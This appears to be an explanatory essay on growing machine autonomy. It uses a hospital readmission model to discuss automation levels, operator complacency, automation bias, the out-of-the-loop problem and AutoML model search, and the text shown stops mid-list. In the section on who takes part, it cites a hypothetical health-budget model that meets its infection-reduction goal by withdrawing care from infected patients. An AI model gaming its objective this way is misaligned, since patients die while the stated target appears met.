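# Growing machine autonomy and what it means for human decision-making

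## Which decisions people and learning systems share

In machine learning, a program works out a rule from past examples instead of following one that a programmer wrote. Banks use such programs to spot fraudulent payments, some courts use them to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend, and hospitals use them to estimate which patients are at risk. Many of these systems provide only decision support, which means that they inform or recommend and a person makes the decision. Learning systems have also taken over choices that specialists used to make when building them, such as which kind of model to use and how to prepare the data, and some now carry out a whole project from a written request.

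A machine's autonomy is how much it decides and does without a person's instruction or approval. Noema's *How To Protect Human Autonomy In An Age Of AI* compares this with autonomy in the human sense, which is a moral and political ideal. Growing machine autonomy may leave people with less autonomy of their own, or free them for decisions that matter more to them.

People make decisions both when they build a learning system and when they use it. The team building a model decides what it should predict and from which data, and its users later decide what to do about a particular case after seeing the prediction. *The Roles and Modes of Human Interactions with Automated Machine Learning Systems* (Khuat, Kedziora and Gabrys, 2022), a review of research on how people work with such software, calls the first kind of involvement "productive" and the second "consumptive". Choices made while building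 the model can determine much of what its users are later able to decide.

### The five phases of a modelling project

Khuat and colleagues divide the work of building and maintaining a model into five phases, together called the machine-learning workflow. For example, a hospital might want to predict which patients will be readmitted within 30 days of going home, so that its nurses can give those patients extra help.

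The work starts with problem formulation and context understanding. The hospital has to turn its wish for fewer returns into something a program can learn, which requires someone who understands the problem in its real setting, including constraints nobody wrote down. They must also define a readmission. CMS's *30-day All-Cause Hospital Readmission measure* (2017), a rule of the US agency that runs the public insurance programme Medicare, counts only unplanned returns. Separating planned from unplanned returns also takes judgement. *An Opportunity to Improve Medicare’s Planned Readmissions Measure* (2017) set out to test whether some returns that Medicare's method labels as planned were actually unplanned.

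Po, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Thirty-Day Readmission Risk Stratification at Hospital Discharge*, worked with the records of one Taiwanese hospital, which did not reliably separate planned from unplanned returns, so they counted both. They could not see returns to other hospitals at all. An earlier figure from the same records had put the readmission rate at 9.7%, because it covered only days 15 to 30 after discharge. Once they added days 1 to 14, the rate was 20.8%. They also had to decide what to do about patients who died within 30 days of discharge. In 128 cases nobody had recorded a readmission before the death, and in the main analysis those patients count as not readmitted, exactly like patients who recovered. (Po and colleagues checked separately what happened if they left such deaths out.)

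The next step is data engineering, which means choosing, cleaning and reshaping the records. Po and colleagues dropped 964 hospital stays that ended in death, since those patients could not be readmitted. They also left out a field for earlier readmissions, which was blank in 99.9% of the records, and filled in missing lengths of stay with the median. The team must also decide which facts the model may use. *Operationalizing clinical artificial intelligence through secure FHIR pipelines* (Oke, 2026) describes an illustrative design for a readmission service that uses only information available at the moment of scoring. If the patient is still on the ward, the model cannot use the final length of stay, however well it would predict the outcome in old records. Some choices depend on ordinary knowledge of the world. Khuat and colleagues point out that a person knows much of human behaviour follows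 the week, and so has a reason to turn a date into a day of the week that a computer lacks.

In model development, the team chooses a type of model, trains it and evaluates the result. It need not choose the most accurate type. *Development and Temporal Validation of a Discharge-Based Administrative Data Risk Model*, on readmission after cancer surgery, describes a deliberate choice of a simpler statistical method that people can understand. Someone also has to decide whether it is worse to miss a patient who will be readmitted or to send a nurse to one who won't. Most models give a probability, so someone must set the threshold above which a patient gets attention.

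Let *p* be a patient's probability of returning, *m* the loss from missing a patient who returns, and *r* the loss from an unneeded review. If the probabilities are sound, flagging a patient is worthwhile when *p* × *m* is greater than (1 − *p*) × *r*, so the threshold for *p* is *r* / (*r* + *m*). Setting the threshold at 0.20 therefore means counting a missed patient as four times as bad as an unneeded review. *Development and Internal Validation of an Electronic Medical Record–Based Machine Learning Model*, a study of frailty in hospital patients, used that threshold. The model flagged 62% of admissions and identified 87% of the frail patients, and about half of its flags were correct. A hospital with fewer staff might well choose a different threshold. Data cannot determine the ratio of *m* to *r*, because it depends on what the hospital values and can afford.

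Deploying a model requires deciding who sees its score, what the model may decide and how to display its output. In Oke's design, a care-coordination nurse sees a risk summary in her list of patients to plan for, and the responsible doctor can see it too. The model may not set the time of discharge, refuse a service or place an order. When the score is unavailable, the screen must show that and not default to "low risk". The hospital in *Development and validation of a machine learning model* displayed its model's predicted discharge date in a separate column beside the date clinicians had entered, so that staff could see both.

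The last stage, monitoring and maintenance, continues for as long as the model is in use. A model trained on old records gets worse as patients, treatments and the codes that clerks enter for them change. *Development and validation of a risk prediction model for 30-day readmission*, on older patients with diabetes and heart failure, includes a plan to compare the model's performance with limits fixed in advance and to watch for changes in the patient population. Software can detect many such changes by itself. When Khuat and colleagues wrote, specialists still decided whether to update a model, weighing the drawbacks of replacing it against those of letting it deteriorate. Their example is DataRobot, a commercial product that runs new "challenger" models in the background alongside the current "champion". The product could easily swap the models automatically, but a designated person approves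 the change.

### Who takes part

Khuat and colleagues count four groups of people who interact with such a system. The table lists the main things each group exchanges with the system, using the hospital's staff as examples.

| Group | At the hospital | What it puts in | What it gets out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical | Data scientists, software engineers | Training data, choice of features, limits on the search for a model, measures of performance and fairness | The model itself, performance figures, comparisons with other models, explanations |
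| Business | Managers, senior nurses as experts on discharge | Requirements, criteria for success, limits on cost | Reports on whether the model meets those criteria |
| Regulatory | Governance staff, outside auditors, government agencies | Test cases | Results of the tests, and a view of how the system reached them |
| End users | Ward nurses and doctors | Real cases, feedback | A result for each case, sometimes with reasons |

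One person can belong to two groups, such as a data scientist who tunes the model and also reports on its fairness to an agency. The groups depend on one another. In 2022, most tools gave managers no easy way to enter a business requirement directly, so a technician had to translate it. Khuat and colleagues count even people who never touch the model as end users, such as a community that benefits from it without knowing. By that definition, the hospital's patients are end users too.

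The regulatory group can catch mistakes that don't show up in accuracy figures. Khuat and colleagues imagine a model that distributes a health budget to minimize infections in a population. An auditor who runs a simple test scenario might find that the model withdraws care from infected people, which reduces infections by letting them die sooner. The model would have met its stated goal, and the fault would lie in the problem formulation, which didn't include keeping patients alive.

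### AutoML, AutonoML and agents

Automated machine learning, or AutoML, is software that makes some of the choices in the workflow, mainly which model and settings to use. A data scientist at the hospital would still decide what counts as a readmission, but she could then give an AutoML program a table of past stays and a measure of success, and the program would train and compare many candidate models.

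Autonomous machine learning, or AutonoML, goes further by running the workflow and keeping its models up to date without needing people. *AutonoML* (2020) outlines a system that monitors a set of working models for signs that patterns in the data have changed, and adapts the models when they have. According to *Automated Deep Learning* (2021), a system cannot be truly autonomous unless it keeps managing its models automatically over time. If the hospital changed the way it records diagnoses, an AutonoML system would have to detect that its predictions had become less accurate and correct them without a technician starting the work.

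Khuat and colleagues want to make human involvement in AutoML unnecessary but still possible. In the published version of their review, Khuat, Kedziora and Gabrys (2023) also hold that AutoML systems are meant to support human decision-making, however autonomous they become. Even if a system is designed for this purpose, people who have the option to step in may lack the time or knowledge to do so.

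An agent is a language model, a program trained on large amounts of text, that pursues a goal over many steps by using tools and acting on the results. An agent asked to build a readmission model could query the hospital's database, write and run the code, read the error messages, try again and draft the report. AutoML software searches among options within a task that somebody has defined, but an agent given a vague request may also have to choose the definition, and with it either 9.7% or 20.8%.

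### Support, blending and complete automation

In *Impacts of Machine Learning on Work*, Crowston and Bolici (2019) collected 131 press articles in English, Italian and Russian about jobs affected by automated systems and did a pilot analysis of them. They split a task into four steps: getting information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. From the cases they drew three patterns of how much a model decides once it is in use, which are coarser than the numbered scales of automation that engineers use.

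In decision support, the system analyses a case and suggests one or a few responses, which a person is free to ignore. At the hospital, the nurse sees a high score, talks to the patient and decides whether to arrange home care. She may have information the model lacks, for instance that a daughter is moving in next week. Po and colleagues have this pattern in mind for any future use of their model. They propose starting with a "silent run", in which the software records scores that no clinician sees. If the hospital later shows clinicians the scores, a score should prompt a nurse's assessment and should not assign care.

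In blended decision-making, the system handles some cases alone and leaves the rest to people. The hospital's software might book a routine telephone call for every low-risk patient and send the other files to the nurse. This saves the most work where easy cases are common, but the software must recognise cases it should not handle. If it wrongly puts a frail man in the low-risk group, no nurse opens his file, and the mistake may stay hidden until he comes back. Crowston and Bolici doubt that an organisation can rely on the people affected to complain.

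Under complete automation, the system performs every step in every case. The software would enrol each patient above the threshold in a home-care programme and turn down everyone else, while staff watched the totals and adjusted the settings. Credit card companies already approve payments in a similar way. Oke's design rules out complete automation for the hospital, and Po and colleagues rule it out there too.

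### Formal authority and real influence

These patterns describe who is supposed to decide. Formal authority is the right to make a decision, while real influence is how far a person's or system's contribution determines the outcome. The two can differ, as in Crowston and Bolici's example of a doctor who may overrule a medical system but risks a malpractice suit if she does and the patient is harmed. The system is formally there to support her decision, but in practice it decides because disagreeing with it is too risky for her.

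Influence over a decision can also shift to software without pressure on anyone. In the World Economic Forum's *The autonomy paradox* (2026), the business executive Tony Bader describes a recruiter with a shortlist, a credit officer with a risk score and a procurement director with a ranked list of suppliers. Each approves the final decision after software has ranked the options, filtered the evidence and set a default. His piece is opinion and does not measure how often this happens, but the hospital example shows how it can. Suppose 80 patients go home on Monday and the nurse's screen lists the 20 with the highest scores. She carefully decides whether each of those 20 gets extra help, but makes no decision about the other 60.

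The team that set the threshold, perhaps a year earlier, and whoever defined a readmission had a large part in the decision about those 60 patients, along with the machine. A filter is not always a loss to the nurse. If she has time for only 20 files, taking them in alphabetical order would also leave 60 patients unseen, with less reason. But she needs to be able to find out that the other files exist, open one, and act on what she reads.

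A signature on the final decision does not show how the system influenced it. Bader wants companies to record what the system ranked, filtered and presented as the default, alongside the name of the person who approved. Oke's design separately records what appeared on the screen and what the clinician then did, but Oke warns against reading too much into either record. A clinician may not have read a displayed score, and one who departs from it may be exercising judgement, so the rate of disagreement alone cannot show who was right.

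As machines make more decisions, people may decide better, or they may only decide less. Deciding less is not harmful in itself, since a nurse who no longer sorts 80 files may judge 20 of them more carefully. But she may also come to approve whatever is at the top of the list. To tell which is happening, researchers have to compare the decisions she and the system make together with those each would have made alone.

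## Levels of automation and failures of supervision, 1951 to 2020

Engineers were dividing work between people and machines long before machines learned from data. In cockpits and control rooms, people who had flown aircraft or run plants by hand began supervising systems that did it for them. Psychologists have studied these supervisors since the 1950s, and most of the terms researchers now use for people who oversee learning systems come from that work.

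### Fitts's list

*Human engineering for an effective air-navigation and traffic-control system* (Fitts, 1951) was meant to help American planners decide which air traffic control jobs to give to machines. The psychologist Paul Fitts edited the report and wrote it with nine colleagues. It lists eleven statements about what people do better than machines and what machines do better than people.

| People do better at | Machines do better at |
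|---|---|
| Detecting faint light or sound | Responding fast to signals, with great but smooth and precise force |
| Perceiving patterns in light or sound | Repetitive, routine tasks |
| Improvising and adapting procedures | Holding information briefly, then erasing all of it |
| Keeping a great deal in memory for years and recalling the relevant part | Deductive reasoning, including calculation |
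| Inductive reasoning | Doing many different things at once |
| Judgement | |

Read literally, the list is a rule to automate whatever machines do better and leave the rest to people. Fitts and his colleagues were more cautious. They compared people only with "present-day machines" and wrote that nobody could foresee what later machines would do. The list rates people as better at inductive reasoning, which means working out a general rule from particular cases. A program does this when it learns from examples, and *Why the Fitts list has persisted throughout the history of function allocation* (de Winter and Dodou, 2011) acknowledges that machine learning has made this item doubtful.

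In 1962 Fitts himself called the effort behind his list "trivial and somewhat misleading". He argued that if psychologists understood exactly how a person performs some task, engineers could presumably build a machine to do it as well or better. A human strength on the list might therefore be only something psychologists had yet to explain. Other critics object to the idea that people and computers have fixed strengths. Dekker and Woods argued in 2002 that giving a task to a computer changes the person's remaining work, and so creates new human strengths and weaknesses that the designer may not expect.

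De Winter and Dodou defend the list as a description of what designers do. Machines in aircraft, robots and cars usually handle data collection and routine control, while people keep diagnosis and planning. That description is fair, but it doesn't show that people can still diagnose problems well after hours of watching a machine do everything else.

In their 1951 report, Fitts and his colleagues advised "great caution" in assuming that people could monitor a complex machine and take over when it broke down. They wrote that a controller could not decide intelligently in an emergency without having understood the traffic for a short time beforehand. They also expected pilots who relied on the autopilot to lose some of their skill in flying by hand, and recommended giving people active jobs in the future system. De Winter and Dodou complain, with some justification, that later writers cite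 the report's list and ignore these pages.

### Ten levels and four stages

Fitts's list assigns each task either to a person or to a machine. Sheridan and Verplank (1978) needed finer distinctions in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, a review of the remote control of underwater vehicles with mechanical arms, because an operator at the surface and a computer could share a job in many ways. They defined a scale of ten levels of automation, from the person deciding everything to the machine deciding everything. The middle column of the table paraphrases the scale's best-known wording, from 2000, and the right-hand column applies the scale to the hospital from the previous section, whose software might arrange home visits for patients at risk of readmission.

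| Level | What the computer does | At the hospital |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gives no help | The nurse reads the files and decides |
| 2 | Offers every option | The screen lists all the kinds of help available |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few | The screen shows three that suit the patient |
| 4 | Suggests one | The screen recommends a home visit |
| 5 | Acts on its suggestion if the person approves | The software books the visit once the nurse agrees |
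| 6 | Allows a limited time for a veto, then acts | The software books the visit at five o'clock unless she cancels it |
| 7 | Acts, and always informs the person afterwards | She receives a notice of every booking |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the person only on request | She can look the booking up |
| 9 | Acts, and itself decides whether to inform the person | She receives a notice only if the software selects the case |
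| 10 | Decides and acts alone, ignoring the person | She has no part in it |

Levels 2 to 4 are all decision support, since the nurse still has to choose and act herself. At level 5, a suggestion that she is too busy to read leads to nothing, but only one level higher it leads to a visit.

A single number does not show which part of the work the computer does. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) therefore splits a task into four stages, each with its own level of automation: acquiring information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. These stages match the four steps that Crowston and Bolici later used to sort press reports about automated jobs.

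A system can be highly automated at some stages and barely automated at others. Suppose the hospital's software automatically collects every patient's records and calculates a probability of readmission, but offers no advice and can't book anything. It's highly automated in the first two stages and hardly at all in the last two. An ordinary infusion pump has the opposite profile, because a nurse examines the patient and chooses the rate, and the pump then delivers the drug for hours without her. Rating both machines "level 5" would hide how the effects of their faults differ. A fault in the software would mislead the nurse about her patient, while a fault in the pump would give the patient the wrong dose even though she had chosen the right one.

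Parasuraman and his colleagues wanted designers to choose a level of automation for each stage by first considering how it would affect the operator's mental workload, skill, complacency and situation awareness (knowledge of what is happening and what is likely to happen next). Designers would then consider how reliable the automation is and how serious its mistakes would be.

People can easily mistake a higher level on the scale for progress. Sheridan remarked in 2000 that people had taken the published levels more seriously than expected. In 2012, a report for the US Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, called levels of autonomy "unproductive" as a basis for planning development.

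### Bainbridge's argument

Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, studied the people who run chemical plants and other industrial processes. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), she argued that automating such a process may increase the difficulties with its human operator instead of removing them.

She begins with the designer, who may see the operator as unreliable and want to remove him. But the designer also makes mistakes, which can become a major source of trouble in the plant. The operator still has to do whatever the designer can't automate, which leaves him with an arbitrary collection of tasks.

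The tasks left to the operator are mostly watching the automatic system and taking over when it goes wrong. Taking over requires manual skill. An experienced operator moves a process to a new setting with few actions and the output changes smoothly, while a beginner repeatedly overshoots and corrects. These skills decay without use, so an expert who has spent years watching may perform like a beginner when he has to take over. If the readings then swing about, he can't easily tell whether the plant is faulty or he has misjudged his own correction. Something is probably already wrong with the process when he takes over, so he needs more skill and a lighter workload than usual.

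The operator also needs to understand the process well enough to invent a response to a fault he hasn't seen before. Bainbridge points out that people recall knowledge more easily when they use it often, and that this kind of knowledge grows only through practice with feedback, so classroom lessons are a poor replacement. The people overseeing the automated plants of 1983 had once run them by hand, and she feared that the next generation would never acquire the skills the plants relied on.

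Even an operator with perfect skill would lack a current picture of the plant. Operators who controlled a process by hand sometimes came into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. An operator called suddenly to an automated process has no time for this and must act on very little information.

Monitoring an automated system is also difficult. Mackworth's experiments, published in 1950, showed that after about half an hour, even highly motivated people can't keep their attention on a source where almost nothing happens. An alarm can replace this monitoring, but somebody then has to notice when the alarm fails. Managers sometimes make operators log readings so that they will look at the dials, but according to Bainbridge, people can write numbers down without noticing what they are.

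The hardest problem Bainbridge raises is how an operator can check a computer's decisions. A company installs the computer because it makes certain decisions better and faster than a person, taking more factors into account. The operator can't repeat those decisions in time to verify them, and can judge only whether the result looks acceptable. But if the company bought the computer because human judgement wasn't good enough for the task, it has little reason to trust that same judgement when the two disagree. Bainbridge calls this "an impossible task". A nurse faces the same difficulty whenever a score based on thousands of past records contradicts her impression of a patient. Unlike many operators in chemical plants, she can try to resolve the disagreement by asking the patient about something that isn't in the records.

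The job is also unpleasant. Bainbridge knew of a plant where managers had to be present at night to keep the operators from switching the process to manual. The National Research Council's *Supervisory Control Systems* (1983) described the same kind of work, in which automation had given operators "very high levels of responsibility and very little to do".

Bainbridge's remedies depend on how quickly a process fails and whether it can safely stop. Where stopping is simple and cheap, the system should shut itself down. If a failure develops within seconds, only an automatic response is fast enough. If engineers can't make that response reliable and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, they should not build the plant. A person can respond to slower failures if they have practised on a simulator or take manual control for a short period in every shift. Nobody can rehearse an unknown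 fault, so the training should teach general strategies. Bainbridge finds it ironic to train operators to follow instructions and then rely on them to supply the intelligence.

She advises designers to make automatic systems fail obviously, because an automatic controller can hide a developing fault by compensating for it until it no longer can. If a person must follow the computer's decisions in detail, the computer must use a method and speed that the person can follow, even when another method would be technically better. The most reliable systems may also need the most spending on training, since their operators get the least practice on the job. A design standard from the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) is similarly cautious about the agency's own equipment, and permits automating a function only where this improves the system's performance without reducing human involvement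 or situation awareness.

*Ironies of Automation* presents an argument and reports no experiment of its own. The studies Bainbridge cites on computer assistance gave mixed results. Ephrath and Young (1981) found that people controlled a single simple process better by hand but did better with an autopilot in a busy simulated cockpit. Johannsen and Rouse found that pilots using an autopilot reported planning less deeply when conditions outside the aircraft were abnormal, but planning more when the aircraft itself had an emergency, perhaps because the autopilot freed them to think. Whether automation makes people less able to decide seems to depend on what else they have to do.

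### Experiments on complacency, automation bias and taking over

Bainbridge's claim that operators stop checking a system that usually works was plausible but hard to prove from accident reports, which leave out the days when nothing happened. In *Performance Consequences of Automation-Induced "Complacency"*, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) tested it in the laboratory. Forty people took part in two experiments on a simple flight simulator. In the main condition, they steered by hand and managed fuel while an automatic system monitored the engine gauges and corrected faults, and they had to step in whenever it missed one.

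For some participants, the automation caught a constant share of faults, either 87.5% or 56.25%. For the others, it switched between the two rates every ten minutes. Participants with constant reliability detected about 33% of the faults that the automation missed, compared with about 82% for those with variable reliability. The difference appeared after roughly 20 minutes. When the researchers removed the steering and fuel tasks and left only the gauges, participants caught nearly all the faults whether the automation's reliability was constant or variable.

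That last result suggests that complacency can be a sensible way to divide limited attention, as long as the machine keeps working. The participants could see the faults, but when they had other work to do, they gave less attention to the part of the job that the machine seemed to be handling. The result also suggests that telling people to be more vigilant will do little if they have three things to watch. Variable reliability kept the participants alert, but no hospital or airline would deliberately make its equipment less reliable at intervals, and Bainbridge had already warned that operators would stop trusting a system if someone artificially increased its failures.

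Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999), in *Does automation bias decision-making?*, studied how people use a machine's recommendations. Eighty students did a simulated flight task that included watching gauges, and half of them had a computer aid that announced events and recommended responses. The researchers told this half that the aid was very reliable but not perfect, while the gauges were always right. Automation bias covers two kinds of error. An error of omission meant missing an event because the aid had not announced it, and an error of commission meant following the aid when the gauges showed that it was wrong.

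On events the aid failed to announce, students without an aid responded correctly 97% of the time, and students with one 59%. When the aid gave a wrong recommendation, students followed it about 65% of the time, though the correct information was on their screens. These effects are large, but the participants were students in a laboratory with nothing at stake. The figures also cover only the occasions when the aid was wrong, so they can't show whether a hospital would do better without one. Later experiments on advice from machine-learning models have had to measure what happens both when the advice is right and when it is wrong.

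After detecting a failure, an operator must also take over the task. People perform worse when they take over from a system they have only been watching, which is known as the out-of-the-loop problem. Endsley and Kiris (1995) studied it in *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation*. Their participants made route decisions for a car journey with the help of an expert system, a program that applies rules written by specialists. The five levels of control ranged from no help, through recommendations and joint decisions, to a system that decided everything. Then the expert system failed, and participants had to decide alone.

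People who had worked under full automation took longer to decide after the failure than people who had worked without help, and they had lower situation awareness. They could report the facts on the display about as well as the others but understood less of what those facts meant for the decision. Levels of automation that kept people choosing among the options reduced the loss. Endsley and Kiris concluded that the most likely cause was the change from actively working on a problem to passively receiving the answer. Lost skill is an unlikely explanation, since the participants had spent too little time with the system to forget how to choose a route.

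The effects of automation depend on which stage of a task the machine takes over. In Endsley and Kaber (1999), *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload*, thirty people performed a simulated control task under different divisions of labour, and the automation failed several times. Automating the execution of actions helped most while everything worked, but people who no longer carried out the actions themselves recovered less well after a failure. Automating the choice among options lowered workload and raised situation awareness but improved performance only slightly. When the person and the computer generated the options jointly, performance was significantly worse than when either did it alone, which casts doubt on the common assumption that any collaboration is safer than a clear division of tasks.

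Endsley and Kiris found less awareness when a machine made the decision, but Endsley and Kaber found more when a machine made the selection. The tasks differed, and a person relieved of one choice in a busy control task may use the time to look around, as Johannsen and Rouse's pilots seem to have done.

### Routine performance against performance in a failure

Designers choosing a level of automation need to know whether such results form a pattern. *Human Performance Consequences of Stages and Levels of Automation* (Onnasch, Wickens, Li and Manzey, 2014) combined 18 experiments. It ranked the systems in each experiment by degree of automation, which increases when a machine takes on later stages of a task or works at a higher level within one stage. It then compared performance while the automation worked, performance when it failed, workload and situation awareness.

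As automation increased, routine performance clearly improved and workload fell, though less consistently. But situation awareness declined, and people performed worse when the automation failed. Wickens and his colleagues have called this pattern the lumberjack effect, because a taller tree falls harder. The harm was most likely when a design moved from analysing information to choosing the action. On this evidence, the hospital's nurse loses little when software that gives her a well-presented risk estimate breaks down, but she may be noticeably worse off if she relies on it for instructions.

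Onnasch and her colleagues analysed only eighteen experiments, which differed in task and in how they measured a failure. They summarised the results by direction and statistical significance, so designers cannot use their analysis to work out exactly how large a loss in a failure accompanies a given gain in routine operation. Most of the experiments took place in simplified laboratory settings.

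Jamieson and Skraaning (2020) challenged the trade-off in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*. They studied licensed operators in a realistic nuclear power plant simulator and did not find the expected pattern. They concluded that a model built largely on laboratory tasks may not carry over to trained professionals in a complex workplace. Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues replied the same year that the study had not properly tested the lumberjack effect, because people must respond to a failure of the automation itself for the test to be valid.

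Both sides have a point. A student in a laboratory lacks the years of training and the nearby colleagues that might each soften the effect of a failure. But an experiment without a suitable automation failure can't show how well people cope with one. Answering the question requires a study in which professionals using realistic equipment face an unexpected breakdown. Such a study is expensive, and each participant can be surprised only once.

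### Endsley's automation conundrum

Mica Endsley, who led the experiments on route choice and levels of control, later served as chief scientist of the US Air Force. Her paper *From Here to Autonomy* (2017) sums up the research in what she calls the automation conundrum. As engineers make a system more automated and reliable, the people overseeing it become less likely to notice critical information and less able to take over when it fails.

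More reliable automation can still be safer despite the conundrum. The share of cases that go wrong is the machine's failure rate multiplied by the share of failures its supervisor misses. In an invented example, a machine fails in 10% of cases and its supervisor catches 80% of the failures, so 2% of cases go wrong. A better machine fails in 1% of cases, but its supervisor is out of practice and catches only 20% of the failures, so 0.8% of cases go wrong. Each failure is now more dangerous, because the supervisor misses four in five instead of one in five. Although the second machine is the better choice, an organisation that uses it would be badly mistaken to count on its supervisors to catch most failures.

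A machine that makes fewer errors can be the worse choice if those errors are the most serious ones. If it handles all the easy cases and fails only where failure kills people, the total number of errors is a poor measure of its safety. The operators Bainbridge described were in this position, because the designers had automated the normal running of the plant and left them to handle the abnormal conditions.

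Endsley's model of human oversight describes what determines *c*. The central factor is the person's situation awareness, because any decision to step in depends on it. Awareness depends on the person's attention and engagement, meaning whether they are actively working on the problem or only looking on. Trust in the automation, competing tasks and workload all influence where attention goes. Designers can affect these factors through the reliability of the automation, displays that make its state and likely next action clear, and the division of work. In dividing the work, they choose the level of automation for each stage, whether control passes back and forth between person and machine over time, and how finely the person can direct the machine, from single actions to whole goals.

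The model shows why the remedies can undermine each other. A clearer display raises awareness only if the person looks at it, and a person who trusts the machine has less reason to look. People trust a more reliable machine more, usually with good reason, and then turn their attention elsewhere, as the participants with the steering and fuel tasks did. The model gives no weights for these influences, so a designer can use it to identify what might go wrong but not to calculate how often.

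### Automation and human control as separate dimensions

Ben Shneiderman, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland, thinks the levels themselves caused some of the damage. On a single scale from 1 to 10, more automation always means less human control. In *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence*, Shneiderman (2020) instead treats automation and human control as separate dimensions, the two axes of a chart, so a design can be high on both. He believes this combination is often, though not always, the right goal. He admits that his own textbook had repeated the one-dimensional view.

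An airbag rightly has high automation and low human control, because nobody could react in time to inflate it. Playing the piano has high human control and low automation, because people play for the sake of playing. A mousetrap has little of either. Shneiderman rates a phone camera high on both. The camera sets the focus and exposure and corrects for a shaking hand, while the photographer previews the picture, chooses the moment and can touch the screen to focus on another spot.

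Shneiderman's most detailed example is a pump that gives pain medicine after surgery. A plain drip delivers a fixed amount, with little automation and little human control. A machine that set the dose from body sensors would have more automation, but sensors can't measure the patient's pain. A pump with a trigger lets the patient decide when to take a dose, and a lock blocks another dose for six to ten minutes and limits the total over one to four hours. In the design Shneiderman favours, the patient squeezes the trigger, software chooses the dose based on the patient's condition and prevents an overdose, and staff in a control centre watch hundreds of pumps for failures.

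The camera and the pump show that a machine can do more without the person losing control, which the ten-level scale wrongly ruled out. In both cases, the person decides what should happen and the machine works out how. The photographer and the patient don't check the machine's calculation of the exposure or dose, but they have information it lacks and soon see or feel the result. The photographer can take the picture again. A patient who forgets about the trigger gets no extra dose, so the pump's design doesn't rely on constant attention.

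It's much harder to combine high automation with high human control when control means catching the machine's mistakes. A driver who must watch a car steer itself and take the wheel within a second or two has full formal control over a highly automated machine, but is in the position that Bainbridge described. Shneiderman's chart places the self-driving cars of 2020 high on automation and too low on human control. He hopes for cars that are high on both by 2040, with regional centres supervising thousands of them, but he has no existing example. In the Boeing 737 MAX, an automatic system could push the aircraft's nose down based on a reading from one sensor. Pilots didn't know about the system and so couldn't control it, because the manual did not mention it and Boeing had not trained them to override it.

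Even the pain pump, which gives the patient a good kind of control, shifts some of the difficulty to the staff. They watch hundreds of pumps for rare failures, and after half an hour they will probably be no better at it than Mackworth's subjects. A single measure of "human control" for the whole design hides this, much as a single level of automation hid the difference between the stages. The same problem arises with a lift, which Shneiderman counts as a design with appropriate human control. The passenger chooses the floor but has no say in how the lift gets there or which caller it serves first. Shneiderman concedes that nobody yet has an objective measure of either dimension. His case rests on examples of good products, and he reports no experiment comparing designs that are high on both dimensions with designs that are high on one.

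Separating automation from human control is still useful for the hospital. Software can read every record overnight and rank all 80 patients, while the nurse decides which kinds of risk should count today, opens any file and corrects a mistaken booking the next morning. She has hours to do this and can talk to the patients, so she can keep most of her control even with high automation. If her job is instead to approve 80 recommendations before lunch and catch the two that are wrong, a larger override button won't help. Shneiderman lists loss of skill and the difficulty of staying vigilant among the problems his framework leaves unsolved.

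## AutoML takes over the choice of model, from 2013

Bainbridge and Endsley studied automation in settings such as aircraft and factories. In the 2010s, computer scientists began to automate part of their own work, the choice of a learning method and its settings. This suits automation because a computer can train a model, score it on data held back from training and try another without a person watching.

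Before a program can learn from data, somebody has to choose its learning algorithm. One example is a decision tree, which makes a prediction by applying a series of tests to a case. Most algorithms also have hyperparameters, which are settings that somebody fixes before training, such as the maximum number of tests a decision tree can apply in a row.

Thornton, Hutter and colleagues (2012), in *Auto-WEKA*, showed how much these choices matter. They ran the 39 classification methods in WEKA, a free collection of learning software, with default settings on 21 datasets. On one dataset, the best method was wrong in 4.93% of cases and the worst in 99.24%. Every method did at least 22% worse than the best on at least one dataset, so none was safe to use everywhere. Many users nevertheless chose a method by its reputation or because it appealed to them, and left its settings at their defaults.

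### The problem Auto-WEKA set out to solve

Auto-WEKA, which Thornton and colleagues presented at a conference in 2013, treats the choice of algorithm as one more setting and searches over algorithms and hyperparameters together. They named this the combined algorithm selection and hyperparameter optimisation problem, or CASH:

$$A^{*}_{\lambda^{*}} \in \underset{A^{(j)} \in \mathcal{A},\ \lambda \in \Lambda^{(j)}}{\operatorname{argmin}} \ \frac{1}{k} \sum_{i=1}^{k} \mathcal{L}\left(A^{(j)}_{\lambda},\ D^{(i)}_{\text{train}},\ D^{(i)}_{\text{valid}}\right)$$

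| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| $\mathcal{A}$ | The set of algorithms the search may use |
| $A^{(j)}$ | One algorithm in that set, number *j* |
| $\Lambda^{(j)}$ | All the possible settings of algorithm *j* |
| $\lambda$ | One particular choice of settings |
| $A^{(j)}_{\lambda}$ | Algorithm *j* with those settings |
| $k$ | The number of equal parts into which the program divides the data |
| $D^{(i)}_{\text{valid}}$ | Part *i* of the data, which the program holds back from training |
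| $D^{(i)}_{\text{train}}$ | The rest of the data, on which the algorithm trains |
| $\mathcal{L}$ | The loss, a number for how badly the trained model does on the part held back |
| argmin | The choice that gives the smallest value of what follows |
| $A^{*}_{\lambda^{*}}$ | The winning algorithm with its winning settings |

Suppose the hospital has 5,000 past stays and *k* is 10. The program trains each candidate on 4,500 stays and tests it on the other 500. It does this ten times, holding back a different 500 each time, and averages the ten losses. In Auto-WEKA, the loss is the share of cases the model gets wrong. The program then chooses the candidate with the lowest average.

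Auto-WEKA can't try every candidate, because its 786 hyperparameters would give more than 10<sup>47</sup> combinations even with at most ten values for each. Many settings also matter only after another choice. For example, the permitted depth of a tree matters only if the program is using trees.

### Bayesian optimisation

Auto-WEKA decides which candidates to try by Bayesian optimisation, a method that uses the results of past trials to pick the next one. It repeats four steps:

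1. Fit a cheap model of past trials. Each trial gives a pair, the settings and the loss they produced. From these pairs, the cheap model predicts the loss for settings nobody has tried, and how uncertain that prediction is. The more successful version of Auto-WEKA uses many decision trees for this and treats disagreement among them as uncertainty.
2. Choose the next trial. The program looks for the settings with the highest expected improvement, $\mathbb{E}[\max(c_{\min} - c(\lambda),\, 0)]$, where $c_{\min}$ is the lowest loss so far and $c(\lambda)$ is the unknown loss of the new settings.
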